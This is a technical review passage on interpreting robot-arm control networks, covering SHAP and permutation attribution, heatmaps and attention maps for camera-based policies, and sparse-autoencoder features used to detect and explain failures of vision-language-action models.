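A bigger problem is that the seven inputs cannot vary independently. Ting, Zaman and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic Analysis for Trajectory Planning of Open-Source 4-DoF Robot Arm*, worked out the geometry of this arm. The direction of the target fixes the base angle, $\theta_1 = \operatorname{atan2}(y, x)$, and the other three joint angles add up to the hand's pitch, $\varphi$. No joint can roll the hand or turn it sideways relative to the arm. If downward pitch is positive, the quaternion therefore has to be

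$$\begin{aligned} q_x &= -\sin\tfrac{\theta_1}{2}\sin\tfrac{\varphi}{2}, & q_y &= \cos\tfrac{\theta_1}{2}\sin\tfrac{\varphi}{2},\\ q_z &= \sin\tfrac{\theta_1}{2}\cos\tfrac{\varphi}{2}, & q_w &= \cos\tfrac{\theta_1}{2}\cos\tfrac{\varphi}{2}. \end{aligned}$$

This imposes three conditions on the inputs:

- The squares of the four quaternion components add up to 1.
- The hand has no roll, so $q_x q_w + q_y q_z = 0$.
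- The heading in the quaternion, $2\arctan(q_z/q_w)$, equals the heading of the position, $\operatorname{atan2}(y, x)$.

Seven inputs with three conditions leave four free numbers, one for each joint.

Shuffling a single input almost always breaks one of these conditions. With the arm pointing straight ahead and the hand level, the quaternion is $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. With the arm turned 90° to the left, it is $(0, 0, 0.71, 0.71)$. Putting the second pose's $q_z$ into the first gives $(0, 0, 0.71, 1)$. Rescaled to unit length, this quaternion has a heading of about 71°, but the hand's position is still straight ahead. No setting of the joints can produce that pose. Kernel SHAP has the same problem because it is a marginal method.

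Height is the exception. Changing $z$ alone breaks none of the conditions, although it may put the target out of reach.

The person or program that calls the solver can still request some impossible poses. youtalk's own demonstration sets the target 10 cm ahead and 10 cm up and leaves the orientation at its default, a level hand pointing forwards. No joint angles within the ±90° limits that Ting and colleagues give can produce that pose. The network still returns four angles, and based on the arm's dimensions, they put the hand at least 5 cm from the target. The average error of 0.0069 radians does not reflect this failure because a recording of the real arm contains only poses that the arm can reach.

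### Two rankings that disagree

Chen and colleagues list the three most important inputs for each network according to both methods:

| Network | Kernel SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $q_z$, $q_w$, $q_x$ | $z$, $q_y$, $x$ |
| Improved | $q_z$, $q_w$, $q_y$ | $q_y$, $q_w$, $q_z$ |
| Focused | $q_z$, $q_w$, $y$ | $q_y$, $z$, $q_x$ |

For the Original and Focused networks, the two methods have no input in common. Two random choices of three inputs out of seven would have none in common only 11% of the time.

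The SHAP lists may describe only the base joint. $q_z$ and $q_w$ top all three lists, and a network can compute the base angle from those two inputs alone. The Focused network's list also omits $z$, even though $z$ has average SHAP values of 0.60 and 0.57 for that network's third and fourth joints. The captions of the SHAP charts assign one panel to each joint, but the text treats the panels as different obstacle scenes.

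For the base joint of the Original network, the SHAP and permutation scores conflict. The average SHAP value of $q_z$ is about 0.6, but no input has a permutation score above 0.019. If the joint angle were a linear function of the inputs, the permutation score of $q_z$ would be between one and two times its average SHAP value on the same data. A nonlinear network could produce the gap if it used $q_z$ only when the other inputs were inconsistent with it. The two analyses may also have used different poses or scales.

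Each score suggests a different fault. If the SHAP value is right, the base angle depends mostly on the quaternion. The arm might then keep pointing forwards when a user requests a point to one side but leaves the orientation at its default. For a target 20 cm away at an angle of 45°, it would miss by about 15 cm. If the permutation scores are right, the base hardly responds to any single input. The highest scores for this joint are just as low in the other two networks, at 0.059 and 0.011. A plot of the predicted base angle against $\operatorname{atan2}(y, x)$ would show whether either fault exists.

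The clearest result is that height, $z$, has the highest permutation score for the third and fourth joints in all three networks, between 0.36 and 0.47. This result is the least affected by impossible poses, since $z$ is the only input that can change by itself. It is good evidence that the networks rely on $z$ for these joints, and that reliance is sound because the arm has to bend them to raise its hand.

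### Balanced attribution and safety margins

Chen and colleagues' main safety claim is that networks that spread importance more evenly over their inputs tend to stay farther from obstacles. To test this, they simulated the arm with two to five randomly placed circular obstacles and a target between 3 and 5 units from the base. They defined clearance as the smallest distance between any link and the edge of any obstacle.

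Their results point the other way. They call the Improved network the most balanced and the Focused network the most specialised, without putting a number on balance. In each of the three scenes for which they give all three clearances, the Focused network has the widest one:

| Scene | Original: clearance, target error | Improved: clearance, target error | Focused: clearance, target error |
|---|---|---|---|
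| First comparison scene | 1.67, 2.06 | 0.86, 1.10 | 2.75, 5.22 |
| Four obstacles | 0.14, not given | 0.19, 4.43 | 0.31, not given |
| One obstacle | 0.9932, 3.2966 | 0.5402, 2.8651 | 1.5604, 3.7536 |

The study's overall summary exactly repeats the row for the single one-obstacle scene, including the error of 2.8651 that Chen and colleagues describe as the Improved network's lowest average. They also treat that network's small clearance as a sign of efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that balance brings wider margins.

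The target errors are a more obvious sign of trouble. The simulated links are 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.0 units long, or 6.3 in total, so the errors of 2.87 to 3.75 units are 45 to 60% of the arm's full length. On the real arm, the same fraction of its reach would be 17 to 23 cm. A hand that never left the base would miss a target by 3 to 5 units. If the target in the first comparison scene followed the stated rules, the Focused network's error of 5.22 units means the hand ended up farther from the target than the base was. In both scenes with complete figures, the networks with wider clearances also have larger errors, and it is easier to avoid obstacles when the hand doesn't have to reach the target.

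These errors may come from the simulation rather than the networks. On the real arm, only the base joint swings the hand left or right. The simulation adds up all four joint angles in one horizontal plane, so bending the elbow moves the hand sideways instead of up or down. The simulated arm also has different proportions from the real one, whose three links beyond the shoulder are 130, 124 and 126 mm long, according to the student project *ELEC60030 Robotic Manipulation Coursework Report 2022* (2022). These lengths add up to the manufacturer's 380 mm. If the networks learned poses in metres and received the simulated targets without rescaling, those targets were also at 8 to 13 times the real arm's reach.

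The simulation's formula raises each link by a fixed amount to make the three-dimensional drawing easier to read, so the hand is always 0.35 units up, whatever the joint angles. Chen and colleagues nevertheless credit the Focused network with vertical movements around obstacles. They also describe smooth paths that anticipate obstacles, but their procedure obtains one set of joint angles per target, so the curves they describe appear to be pictures of the arm in a single position.

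None of the networks receives any information about obstacles, so none can adjust its output to avoid them. For a given target, each network returns the same angles whether the table is empty or full. The scenes also always used the default orientation, so the quaternion components that rank highest under SHAP never changed.

The claim would not hold even if the simulation were fixed. For a given position and pitch, the real arm has two possible solutions, elbow up or elbow down, and its joint limits usually rule out one of them. Two accurate networks would then give nearly the same angles and have nearly the same clearance, even if their attribution scores were very different. So a link between balance and clearance could only come from the networks' errors.

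### What partial-dependence plots could reveal

A partial-dependence plot shows how the average output changes as one input moves through its range. For input $i$ it plots

$$\text{PD}_i(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(a, X_{\text{others}})\big],$$

where the average runs over the other inputs in the data. Chen and colleagues describe using 20 values of each input. They also drew heat maps for pairs of important inputs on a 10 × 10 grid, with colour showing the average joint angle. To measure how far a pair acts together, they add up

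$$\big|f_{ij}(a,b) - f_i(a) - f_j(b) + f_0\big|$$

over the grid. Here $f_{ij}$ is the average output with both inputs set, $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the averages with one set, and $f_0$ is the overall average. The total is zero if the two inputs' average effects simply add up.

They interpret the Improved network's smoother heat maps as a sign that it is more robust. But the maps show the average joint angle, which should vary sharply in some places, so a smoother map is not necessarily better.

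These plots are better suited to finding abrupt changes in a joint angle. Chen and colleagues mention in their introduction that a small change in $q_z$ can flip the sign of the second joint's angle when $x$ exceeds 0.2 m. This is the closest thing in the study to a hidden failure mode. A robot following a smooth path through that region might suddenly swing its shoulder across.

A network could acquire such a jump by switching between the two elbow solutions. Suppose the wrist has to be 18 cm from the shoulder. With links of 130 and 124 mm, an elbow bend of either +90° or −90° puts it there. These networks are continuous functions, so one that uses +90° for some targets and −90° for nearby ones must output every angle in between for targets that lie between them. At 0° the arm is straight and the wrist is 25.4 cm from the shoulder, more than 7 cm too far. If the band of bad targets is narrow,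 it barely affects the average error.

Whether this happens depends on the training data. Ting and colleagues restrict the elbow to one side to match the robot's software, which leaves only one solution. Synthetic data without that restriction would contain both.

A partial-dependence plot could easily miss such a band. The $x$ coordinate can range over about 76 cm, so a plot with 20 evenly spaced values samples $x$ only every 4 cm. Averaging over poses also turns the jump into a gentle slope if it occurs at a different $x$ for each pose. If an input raises a joint angle for half the poses and lowers it equally for the rest, the effects cancel and the plot is flat. Drawing a separate curve for each pose avoids both averaging problems.

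A steep curve can also be correct, because the correct base angle changes very quickly near the base axis. With $x$ at 1 cm, moving $y$ from 1 cm to −1 cm turns it by 90°. The sign flip that Chen and colleagues mention might never occur at a pose the arm can reach, since changing $q_z$ alone produces an invalid quaternion. Testing for a fault would require following a path of valid poses and comparing the network's angles with the exact solution.

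### A sounder version of the study

The exact solution makes a much better study possible with little computing time. A tester could choose values for the four free numbers (heading, horizontal distance, height and pitch), discard poses outside the joint limits and compute the seven inputs for each remaining pose. Thirty values of each number give 810,000 poses, which a network that runs 1,000 times a second could process in under 15 minutes. The tester could then map position error and sudden joint movements over the whole workspace.

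For this kind of controller, such a map would find failures more directly than any attribution score, and attribution could then help explain them. Shapley values for the four free numbers need only 16 subsets and use no impossible poses as long as the combinations stay within reach. But they cannot show whether the network takes its heading from the position or from the quaternion, because the two always agree. To find out, the tester has to make them disagree, for example by replacing the quaternion with the default one. Another useful check is to reverse the sign of all four quaternion components, which leaves the orientation unchanged and so should leave the joint angles unchanged.

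*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial compressed-air systems, plots SHAP values against the raw inputs to check whether a controller has learned physically plausible relationships. In the same kind of plot for the arm, the combined contribution of $x$, $y$ and the quaternion to the base angle should rise steadily with the heading, and the contribution of $z$ should be close to zero.

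Testing the claim about balance would require a definition of it. One candidate is

$$B = -\frac{1}{\ln 7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is input $i$'s share of the total absolute attribution. $B$ is 1 if all the shares are equal and 0 if one input has everything. It would also require many more networks. With three, balance and error would fall into any given order by chance one time in six. Training 20 copies of each design from different random starting weights would show whether balance predicts error within a design as well as between designs.

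A correct network should give some inputs far more weight than others at the base joint, because the base angle depends on the heading and not on the height.

### Moving a lever with the same arm

Four years earlier, *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations* (Remman and Lekkas, 2021) applied SHAP to a reinforcement-learning policy on the real OpenManipulator-X. The policy had to move a lever to within 0.025 radians of a target angle. It received 20 inputs, including joint angles and velocities, the hand's distance from the lever's base, and the lever's current and desired angles. Its four outputs moved three joints and the gripper. It trained for 1,500 episodes in a fast simulator and 300 in a more accurate one, then ran five test episodes on the real arm.

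In Episodes 2, 3 and 4 the arm pushed the lever too far, and in Episode 2 it then grasped the lever's base while trying to correct the mistake. After watching the robot and plotting its errors, Remman and Lekkas attributed this to inaccurate friction and dimensions in the simulators. They applied SHAP only to Episode 1, which had gone well, and used the other four episodes as background data.

The lever's current and desired angles scored highest, followed by the hand's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever. The joint angles scored surprisingly low, given that the policy controls those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that SHAP's assumption of independent inputs had distorted the result. Alternatively, the policy may have used the distances instead, since they contain much of the same information. Freezing the joint-angle inputs during a run would have helped to distinguish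 between the two explanations.

The background data also created a blind spot. The lever and the arm were bolted to the same board, so the inputs for the lever's position had the same values in every real episode. An input that never differs from its background value gets a SHAP value of zero, however the policy uses it. Someone had measured the lever's position by hand, and an error there could have spoiled every attempt without affecting the SHAP values.

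Remman and colleagues later cut the inputs to eight, mainly to make the scores easier to interpret, and compared ordinary marginal values with causal ones. They picked three moments from 15 real episodes, one each of the arm pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. Their causal ordering placed the desired lever angle first, then the three joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

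The marginal method generally gave more weight to the distances, while the causal method gave more to the joint angles. During the pull, the two distances made up over half of the total marginal score for three of the four outputs. At the moment of grasping, the lever's current angle had the highest marginal score but the lowest causal score overall, which Remman and colleagues found odd. They suggest that the causal method gives some of the lever angle's credit to inputs earlier in the ordering.

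The ordering was a compromise. The desired angle neither affects nor depends on the other inputs, but the program required it to have a place in the order. The program also had to treat the joint angles as causes of the gripper opening, which they need not be. The desired angle's scores were similar under both methods, which suggests that its placement did little harm.

Remman and colleagues preferred the causal explanations for agreeing better with human intuition, but this agreement is weak evidence about the policy. People expect joint angles to matter because they know how arms work, and the causal ordering builds the same knowledge into the scores. A joint angle can get a high causal score only because it affects the distances.

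Which scores are more useful depends on the fault. If software calculates the hand's position from the joint sensors, a bad sensor corrupts both the joint angle and the distances, and causal values are the better guide. Marginal values are the better guide when a programming error corrupts only the distances. Testing either prediction would require introducing the fault and watching the lever.

Attribution scores did not lead to the discovery of a defect in either lever study. Remman and Lekkas say that, beyond the ranking of the inputs, they found it hard to interpret the plots in a way that raised or lowered their trust in the policy. Such limited testing was common at the time. Hickling and colleagues describe a 2021 review of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which Wells and Bednarz found little testing and complained that many explanations contained too much information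 to be clear.

*SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses SHAP attribution scores during training to adjust how strongly each state input influences a continuous-control policy. A misleading score could therefore change the controller's behaviour as well as a person's understanding of it.

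## Heatmaps and internal features of trained camera-based policies

A 256 by 256 pixel colour image contains almost 200,000 numbers, and none of them has a fixed meaning such as the height of the target. To find out what a camera-based policy relies on, researchers have either drawn attribution scores over the image or searched the network's internal activity for quantities that a person can recognise.

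### Success with the wrong parts of the image

*Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (Kim and Choi, 2023), from the Korean institute KAIST, was an early attempt at the first approach. It studied small policies that use a 2016 design. Convolutional layers turn the camera image into feature points, which are pairs of image coordinates that mark where a learned visual pattern appears. Later layers combine these points with the joints' positions and velocities and output a torque for each joint.

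Three of the policies ran in simulation. One moved a two-joint arm to one of four targets, another used a seven-joint arm to insert a peg in a hole, and the third used a seven-joint arm to open a door with a hook. The fourth policy ran on a real two-armed Baxter robot and had to bring a block in the right hand to the left hand, which it could locate only from the image.

Kim and Choi had to adapt attribution methods made for image classifiers. They weighted each joint's scores by how far the hand moves per unit of torque. To keep the scores for different joints from cancelling out, they flipped the signs of the weights that lead to negative torques, and they treated negative inputs similarly. The resulting scores measure how much an input contributes to movement but not in which direction, so an input that pulls the hand away from the target looks the same as one that pulls it closer.

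Kim and Choi drew the heatmaps with Deep Taylor Decomposition, a form of relevance propagation. In the simulated reaching task, most feature points were on the target, but two irrelevant points elsewhere in the image also scored highly. For the peg policy, a point on the desk scored highly. The door policy had even more irrelevant points, and they scored higher than the relevant ones. The Baxter policy used the block and the arm, but also areas at the top right and bottom of the image. All four policies still completed their tasks, which surprised Kim and Choi. They concluded that a policy can succeed without using the image features a person would consider relevant.

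This evidence partly supports one of the four claims about a feature, reliance. The scores come from the trained network, and a background point with a high score probably does affect the torques. But the effect may be constant, because a feature point on the desk has the same coordinates at every step if neither the camera nor the desk moves. For example, a torque might be $2p + 3c$, where $p$ is a coordinate of the target and $c$ is a coordinate of a point on the desk that always equals 0.5. When $p = 0.4$, the contributions are 0.8 and 1.5, so the desk gets 65% of the relevance even though a fixed offset of 1.5 would have the same effect. The marginal Shapley value of $c$ would be zero, as it was for the lever's fixed position in the study by Remman and Lekkas.

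The dependence could still cause trouble. If someone put a new object on the desk and the feature point jumped to it, changing $c$ to 0.1, the torque would fall by 1.2. Kim and Choi did not test such a change, so their study does not show that the dependence is spurious or causes failure. They also did not redesign a policy to remove it. Their successful runs show only that the dependence did no visible harm under the conditions they used.

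### How the scores change during a run

Kim and Choi also added up the scores for each kind of input. The image accounted for about 20% of the total in simulated reaching, 60% in peg insertion, 30% in door opening and 35% on the Baxter. Position was generally the most important kind of input and velocity the least.

These shares changed in much the same way in all four tasks. The image's share was large at the first step, then dropped steeply while the share of the joint positions rose. Kim and Choi attribute this to the training method, guided policy search, which first finds a good trajectory for each starting condition and then trains one network to follow all of them. At the first step, the arm's position does not show where the target is, so the policy needs the image. Once the arm has started along one of the trajectories, its joint positions are enough to tell which one it is on.

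That explanation suggests that the policy could stop using the image and miss a target that moves late in the run. Kim and Choi moved the target partway through some runs, to random places between the trained targets. The position share fell at once while the image and velocity shares rose, and the position share recovered after several steps. So the image still affected the torques after the first steps. However, they do not give a success rate for these runs, so it is unclear whether the policy adapted well enough.

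Kim and Choi checked their results with two more attribution methods, Relative Attributing Propagation and Guided Backpropagation, and found the same trends. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods in effect multiply a gradient by the input's own value, so a joint's velocity has to score close to zero when the joint has almost stopped. Kim and Choi conclude from the falling velocity scores that velocity controls large movements far from the target and position controls fine movements near it, but the scores would probably fall near the target anyway because the arm slows down.

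The study is now mainly of historical interest because each of its policies learned a single task from a few conditions, but researchers still study when a policy uses its camera. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (2026) describes later research suggesting that policies underuse the camera during transitions between movements because proprioception is easier to exploit. It also argues for estimating the image's effect on each action instead of treating visual importance as fixed for a model.

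### Grad-CAM on newer policies

Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, each of which records how strongly one visual pattern appears at each place in the image. If $A^k_p$ is the activity of map $k$ at place $p$, $N$ is the number of places and $u$ is the output to explain, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial u}{\partial A^k_p}, \qquad H_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Big).$$

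The method weights each map by its average gradient, $\alpha_k$, then sums the weighted maps and sets negative values in the sum to zero to get the heatmap $H$.

Averaging the gradient over all positions in a feature map makes sense for a classifier, whose output depends mostly on whether an object is present, but it can fail for a robot policy, whose output also depends on where the object is. Suppose one feature map responds to cups, and a joint command equals the map's total activity in the right half of the image minus its total activity in the left half, so that the arm turns towards the cup. The gradient is +1 everywhere on the right and −1 everywhere on the left, so it averages to zero. Wherever the cup appears in the image, the heatmap is blank, although the cup alone determines the command.

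Setting negative values to zero is also questionable for a controller. Image regions that drive a joint in its negative direction disappear from the heatmap, but they would appear if the engineer had reversed the joint's sign convention.

Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, used a modified Grad-CAM on Octo, a general-purpose policy trained on data from real robots. They ran Octo in a simulated industrial setting, where its performance dropped considerably even though the tasks and images had changed little. They concluded from the heatmaps and the tests that Octo has trouble generalising to new images and connecting instructions to what the camera shows. They used the heatmaps to explain a failure they already knew about from the drop in performance, which is a more modest use than finding a hidden one.

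In *SIR*, Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of heatmaps. They applied Grad-CAM to an ordinary image-based policy, the baseline for their own graph-based design, as it closed a kitchen drawer in simulation. In the four steps they show, the highlighted area moves between the arm, the gripper and the counter or drawer. Over the whole run, it covered nearly the entire image, and they considered the heatmaps too imprecise to help them understand the policy or its training data.

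That is a single task, and combining the highlighted areas from a whole run always makes the result look broader. The example is still discouraging because the policy did well at this task, with a success rate of 85.5%. A heatmap that covers everything could mean that the policy uses the whole scene or that the method is too coarse to separate its parts. When Mattes and colleagues added three to nine unfamiliar objects to the scene, the policy's average success rate on the two drawer tasks fell from 49.75% to 46.25%, a drop small enough to be chance. So the broad heatmap was not a sign of great sensitivity to clutter in those tasks.

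### Why attention weight does not prove influence

VLAs are built on transformers, which divide their input into tokens. A token can be a patch of the image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action. At each layer, a token collects information from the others according to

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j .$$

The attention weight $a_{ij}$ sets how much of the value $v_j$ token $i$ receives from token $j$. Each layer performs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads. An attention heatmap shows the weights but not the values.

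In *AimBot*, a typical example, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2025) drew aiming lines and crosshairs on the camera images to show where the gripper was pointing, and trained three VLAs on the altered images. They plotted attention from the action tokens to the image for one of the three, OpenVLA-OFT. Attention was concentrated on the relevant objects in the model trained with the aiming lines, and spread over the scene in the ordinary model. But the plot shows only head 11 of layer 1. The language model inside OpenVLA-OFT has more than a thousand heads, and another might have shown the opposite.

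Dai and colleagues have much better evidence from running the robots. On five real tasks, OpenVLA-OFT's successes rose from 21 to 36 out of 50 trials, and grasps at the wrong position fell from 22 to 7 across the three models. The heatmap might show part of the reason, but the case for the aiming lines would be about as strong without it.

*WorldGuide* (2026) says that maps with little attention on walls and countertops demonstrate "strong immunity to visual distractor noise". Showing immunity would require adding distractors and checking whether the policy's actions change.

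One reason a large attention weight can have a small effect is that it is multiplied by a value, which may be small. *ATA* (2026), which uses attention maps to mask irrelevant parts of the image, notes that its maps do not depend on these values. Suppose an action token gives a patch of wall a weight of 0.8 and the cup a weight of 0.2. If the wall's value is 0.1 and the cup's is 2, the wall contributes 0.08 and the cup contributes 0.4, five times as much, despite having a quarter of the weight.

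Some tokens also attract attention in every image, whatever it shows, so a bright patch at one of them is weak evidence about the scene. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) excluded two such tokens from their study of internal features. The internal vectors of these two tokens were also far longer than the rest.

It is also unclear what a token represents in later layers, because each token has already collected information from others. Attention to a patch of wall may bring in information about the cup. Information about the wall may also have moved to other tokens, so low attention to the wall in a late layer does not show that the wall had no effect.

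A comparison on π0.5 suggests that these worries arise in practice. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) found that attention was spread widely over irrelevant background, while a score based on interventions highlighted the gripper and the object.

Interventions on internal activity give stronger evidence, but researchers often approximate them. Activation patching runs a policy with one instruction, replaces part of its internal activity with activity from a run with another instruction, and measures the change in the action. This takes a separate run for every part tested. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from a gradient. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activities under the two instructions, the estimate is

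$$\Delta u \approx (h_B - h_A)\cdot \frac{\partial u}{\partial h}\Big|_{h_A}.$$

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods. The estimate closely followed the true effect for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, especially in the early layers, so a method that works on one VLA can be unreliable on another. In GR00T, changing the direction named in an instruction barely changed the internal activity but had large estimated effects on the action. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

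### Sparse autoencoders

Internal activity is hard to interpret because individual neurons rarely have a clear meaning. A network can represent more quantities than it has neurons by spreading each quantity over several of them.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three facts as directions:

- the gripper is about to close: $(1, 0)$
- the arm is about to descend: $(-0.5, 0.87)$
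- the bowl is in the gripper: $(-0.5, -0.87)$

A value of −0.5 on the first neuron could mean that the arm is about to descend or that the gripper holds the bowl. If the arm is about to descend and the gripper is about to close, the activity is the sum of the first two directions, $(0.5, 0.87)$. Both neurons are active, but neither alone shows which facts are true.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns such directions from recorded activity. For each activity vector it outputs a code with one number per direction, and the numbers cannot be negative. In the example, the code for $(0.5, 0.87)$ is $(1, 1, 0)$, which shows the two true facts separately. Researchers call the directions features, in a different sense from the features of a scene. If $x$ is the activity, $\alpha_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $u_i$ is its direction, training minimises

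$$\Big\|x - b - \sum_i \alpha_i u_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \alpha_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of the activity. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, rewards using few features at once. This matters because the method breaks down if too many are active. With all three facts true at equal strength, the directions above add up to $(0, 0)$, and no code could recover them.

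Autoencoder training uses no labels, so someone still has to work out what each feature means. The reconstruction is also imperfect. The autoencoder that Ahmed and colleagues fitted to layer 20 of OpenVLA has 16,384 features for 4,096 neurons, with about 50 active at a time. On one set of tasks, the features left about a fifth of the variation in the activity unexplained, and a dependence that leads to failure could be in that fifth.

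### Memorised and general features

Ahmed and colleagues report on a study, also from 2026, in which Swann and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to π0.5 and OpenVLA. Many of the features were interpretable, and changing them could steer the policy. But most features were memorised, meaning they were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most 10% were general, and on OpenVLA fewer than 0.5% were.

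This could matter for hidden failures because a policy that depends on features tied to particular training scenes might have few useful features in a new one. However, the features may also look memorised because of how the autoencoder was fitted, the explanation Ahmed and colleagues argue for.

Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before fitting the autoencoder. Averaging reduces a signal of strength 1 that occurs at only one of 270 tokens to less than 0.004, but it preserves the general appearance of the scene, which affects many tokens. A person then looked at the episodes in which each feature was active and named the feature, but nobody tested the names on other episodes. MIND, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, instead fits the autoencoder to every token separately and assigns names by a fixed rule.

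The rule starts from a list of concepts chosen in advance. Some describe the current state, such as whether the gripper holds the bowl, and others describe the next action, such as whether the gripper will close. For each feature and concept, it calculates

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings with the concept true}}{\text{all firings}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{firings with the concept true}}{\text{all cases with the concept true}} .$$

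A feature fires when its strength exceeds a threshold, which is set in turn to four values from 0 to 30% of the feature's maximum. A concept qualifies if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. The feature takes the name of the qualifying concept with the highest recall. The name is kept only if it meets the same standards on new episodes, the feature fires in at least five of them, and no single episode accounts for more than half of the firings.

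On OpenVLA, the new episodes included starting positions and a task that were not used in any part of the method. Some feature names were still accurate in these episodes, while individual neurons, random directions and an untrained copy of the policy produced no names that were. The test is less demanding on other models. For LingBot-VLA, another VLA, the features covered 37 to 39 of 74 concepts in a pot-lifting task, but random directions also covered 14.

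These results show that some features are general, but not that most are. At most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features (0.36%) kept a name at unseen starting positions, which is no higher than the proportion Swann and colleagues found. The two proportions aren't strictly comparable, since a feature can be general without matching any concept on the list, and far more features had names on π0.5. But Ahmed and colleagues did not report fitting an autoencoder to averaged tokens from their own recordings, which would have tested their explanation directly.

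### Clamping a feature

A feature's name describes only when the feature is active. To test whether a feature affects OpenVLA's actions, Ahmed and colleagues clamped it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength at every step and let the simulated robot run in closed loop. They tested 14 combinations of a task set and a motion concept, covering seven movements.

In 12 of the 14 cases, the clamp made the arm perform the named movement. The share of steps with that movement rose from 0–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Clamping other features or adding random directions of the same size never raised the share by more than 0.08 in these cases. The two exceptions were both downward movements, where the share rose from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54. Clamping all the features named for downward movement at once raised it to 1.00.

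This is much stronger evidence of reliance than a heatmap, because somebody changed an internal value and watched what the robot did. But holding a feature at 1.5 times its maximum for a whole run puts the policy in a state it does not normally enter, a weakness shared with off-manifold inputs. The test shows that the feature can move the arm, but not how much it moves the arm at its usual strength.

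The results for π0.5 show the risk of skipping the test. Clamping a feature named for movement in the $+x$ direction reduced the share of steps that moved that way from 0.36 to 0.06. Other features tended to be active before movement in the $-x$ direction, but were too imprecise to be named, and they pushed the arm towards $+x$. Clamping one of these raised the share of $+x$ steps to 1.00 and reduced task success from 1.00 to 0.

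Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal with directions fitted to labelled data, so the autoencoder did not cause it. They attribute it to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and say that a feature's name still identifies a quantity through which the policy acts. That seems reasonable, but a feature can predict an action with over 90% precision and still have the opposite effect on it, so anyone who used the names to correct the robot would have pushed it the wrong way.

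### Detecting a failure and explaining it

MIND also uses the named features to detect failures while the robot is running. For each feature it keeps five numbers: whether the feature is on, how often it was on during the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched on or off. A logistic model combines these numbers into a score, $s = w \cdot z + w_0$, and MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames in a row. On OpenVLA, keeping only the first number for each feature made detection clearly worse on two of the three sets of tasks.

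For π0.5 in simulation, Ahmed and colleagues moved and turned the objects until about 30% of attempts failed. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for detecting failures was 0.991 with the named features and 0.988 with the raw activity. The test had 77 failures and 88 successes, so this difference is too small to favor either method.

The named features detected failures sooner, a median of 10 steps after they began instead of 25. They also detected 99% of failures instead of 95%, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts instead of 6%, but each of these two percentage differences comes from only about three attempts. The main result is that using named features reduces accuracy little, if at all.

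The feature names may explain an alarm. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. An observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. MIND reports an early closure if the feature "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, because the network was then about to close the gripper without representing the bowl as within reach. If both features were on while the gripper was still short of the bowl, that would suggest a misjudged position.

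The score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into contributions from each concept:

$$s - \bar s = \sum_j w_j (z_j - \bar z_j),$$

where the bars mark averages over successful attempts. In one recorded OpenVLA failure, the command to close the gripper contributed 30%, and no feature for a grasped bowl ever came on. But the largest contribution, 32%, came from the silence of features that are on in every ordinary frame, which says only that something was unusual.

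These contributions explain why the alarm sounded, but the robot may have failed for a different reason. Much of the diagnosis also depends on features being off, which is weak evidence because the naming rule accepts a recall as low as 0.05. A named feature may therefore be off in 95% of the cases where its concept is true, although several features with the same name can partly make up for this. A better test would be to strengthen or suppress the "near the bowl" feature just before the gripper closes and see whether it closes at a different time.

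A language model turns the record into a short note, but the notes are often wrong about the type of failure. They matched what happened in the simulator for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record matched for 16. Ahmed and colleagues think their list of concepts covers too few stages of the task to separate the types of failure.

MIND's list of concepts also limits which spurious features it can reveal. The list covers the robot's movements, its contact with objects and the stages of the task, so no concept would show that a policy relied on the camera's viewpoint or a mark on the table. Someone could add a concept for such a shortcut, but only if they already suspected it.

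### Results on a physical robot

Ahmed and colleagues also tested MIND on a real Franka Panda arm running π0.5. In one task the robot put a pot on a stove and covered it with a lid, and in the other it stacked cups. The features' names still applied on new attempts for 14 concepts in the stove task and 6 in the cup task, while single neurons and random directions produced no names for these concepts.

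Detection was much worse than in simulation. The main version of the monitor had an AUROC of 0.70 on the stove task and 0.60 on the cups, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for the raw activity, and all four confidence intervals include chance. The best variants reached 0.84 and 0.70. All the variants were fixed beforehand, but these two were chosen after the scores were known, so their scores are probably too high. The best stove variant caught 8 of 11 failures, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and gave a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful attempts.

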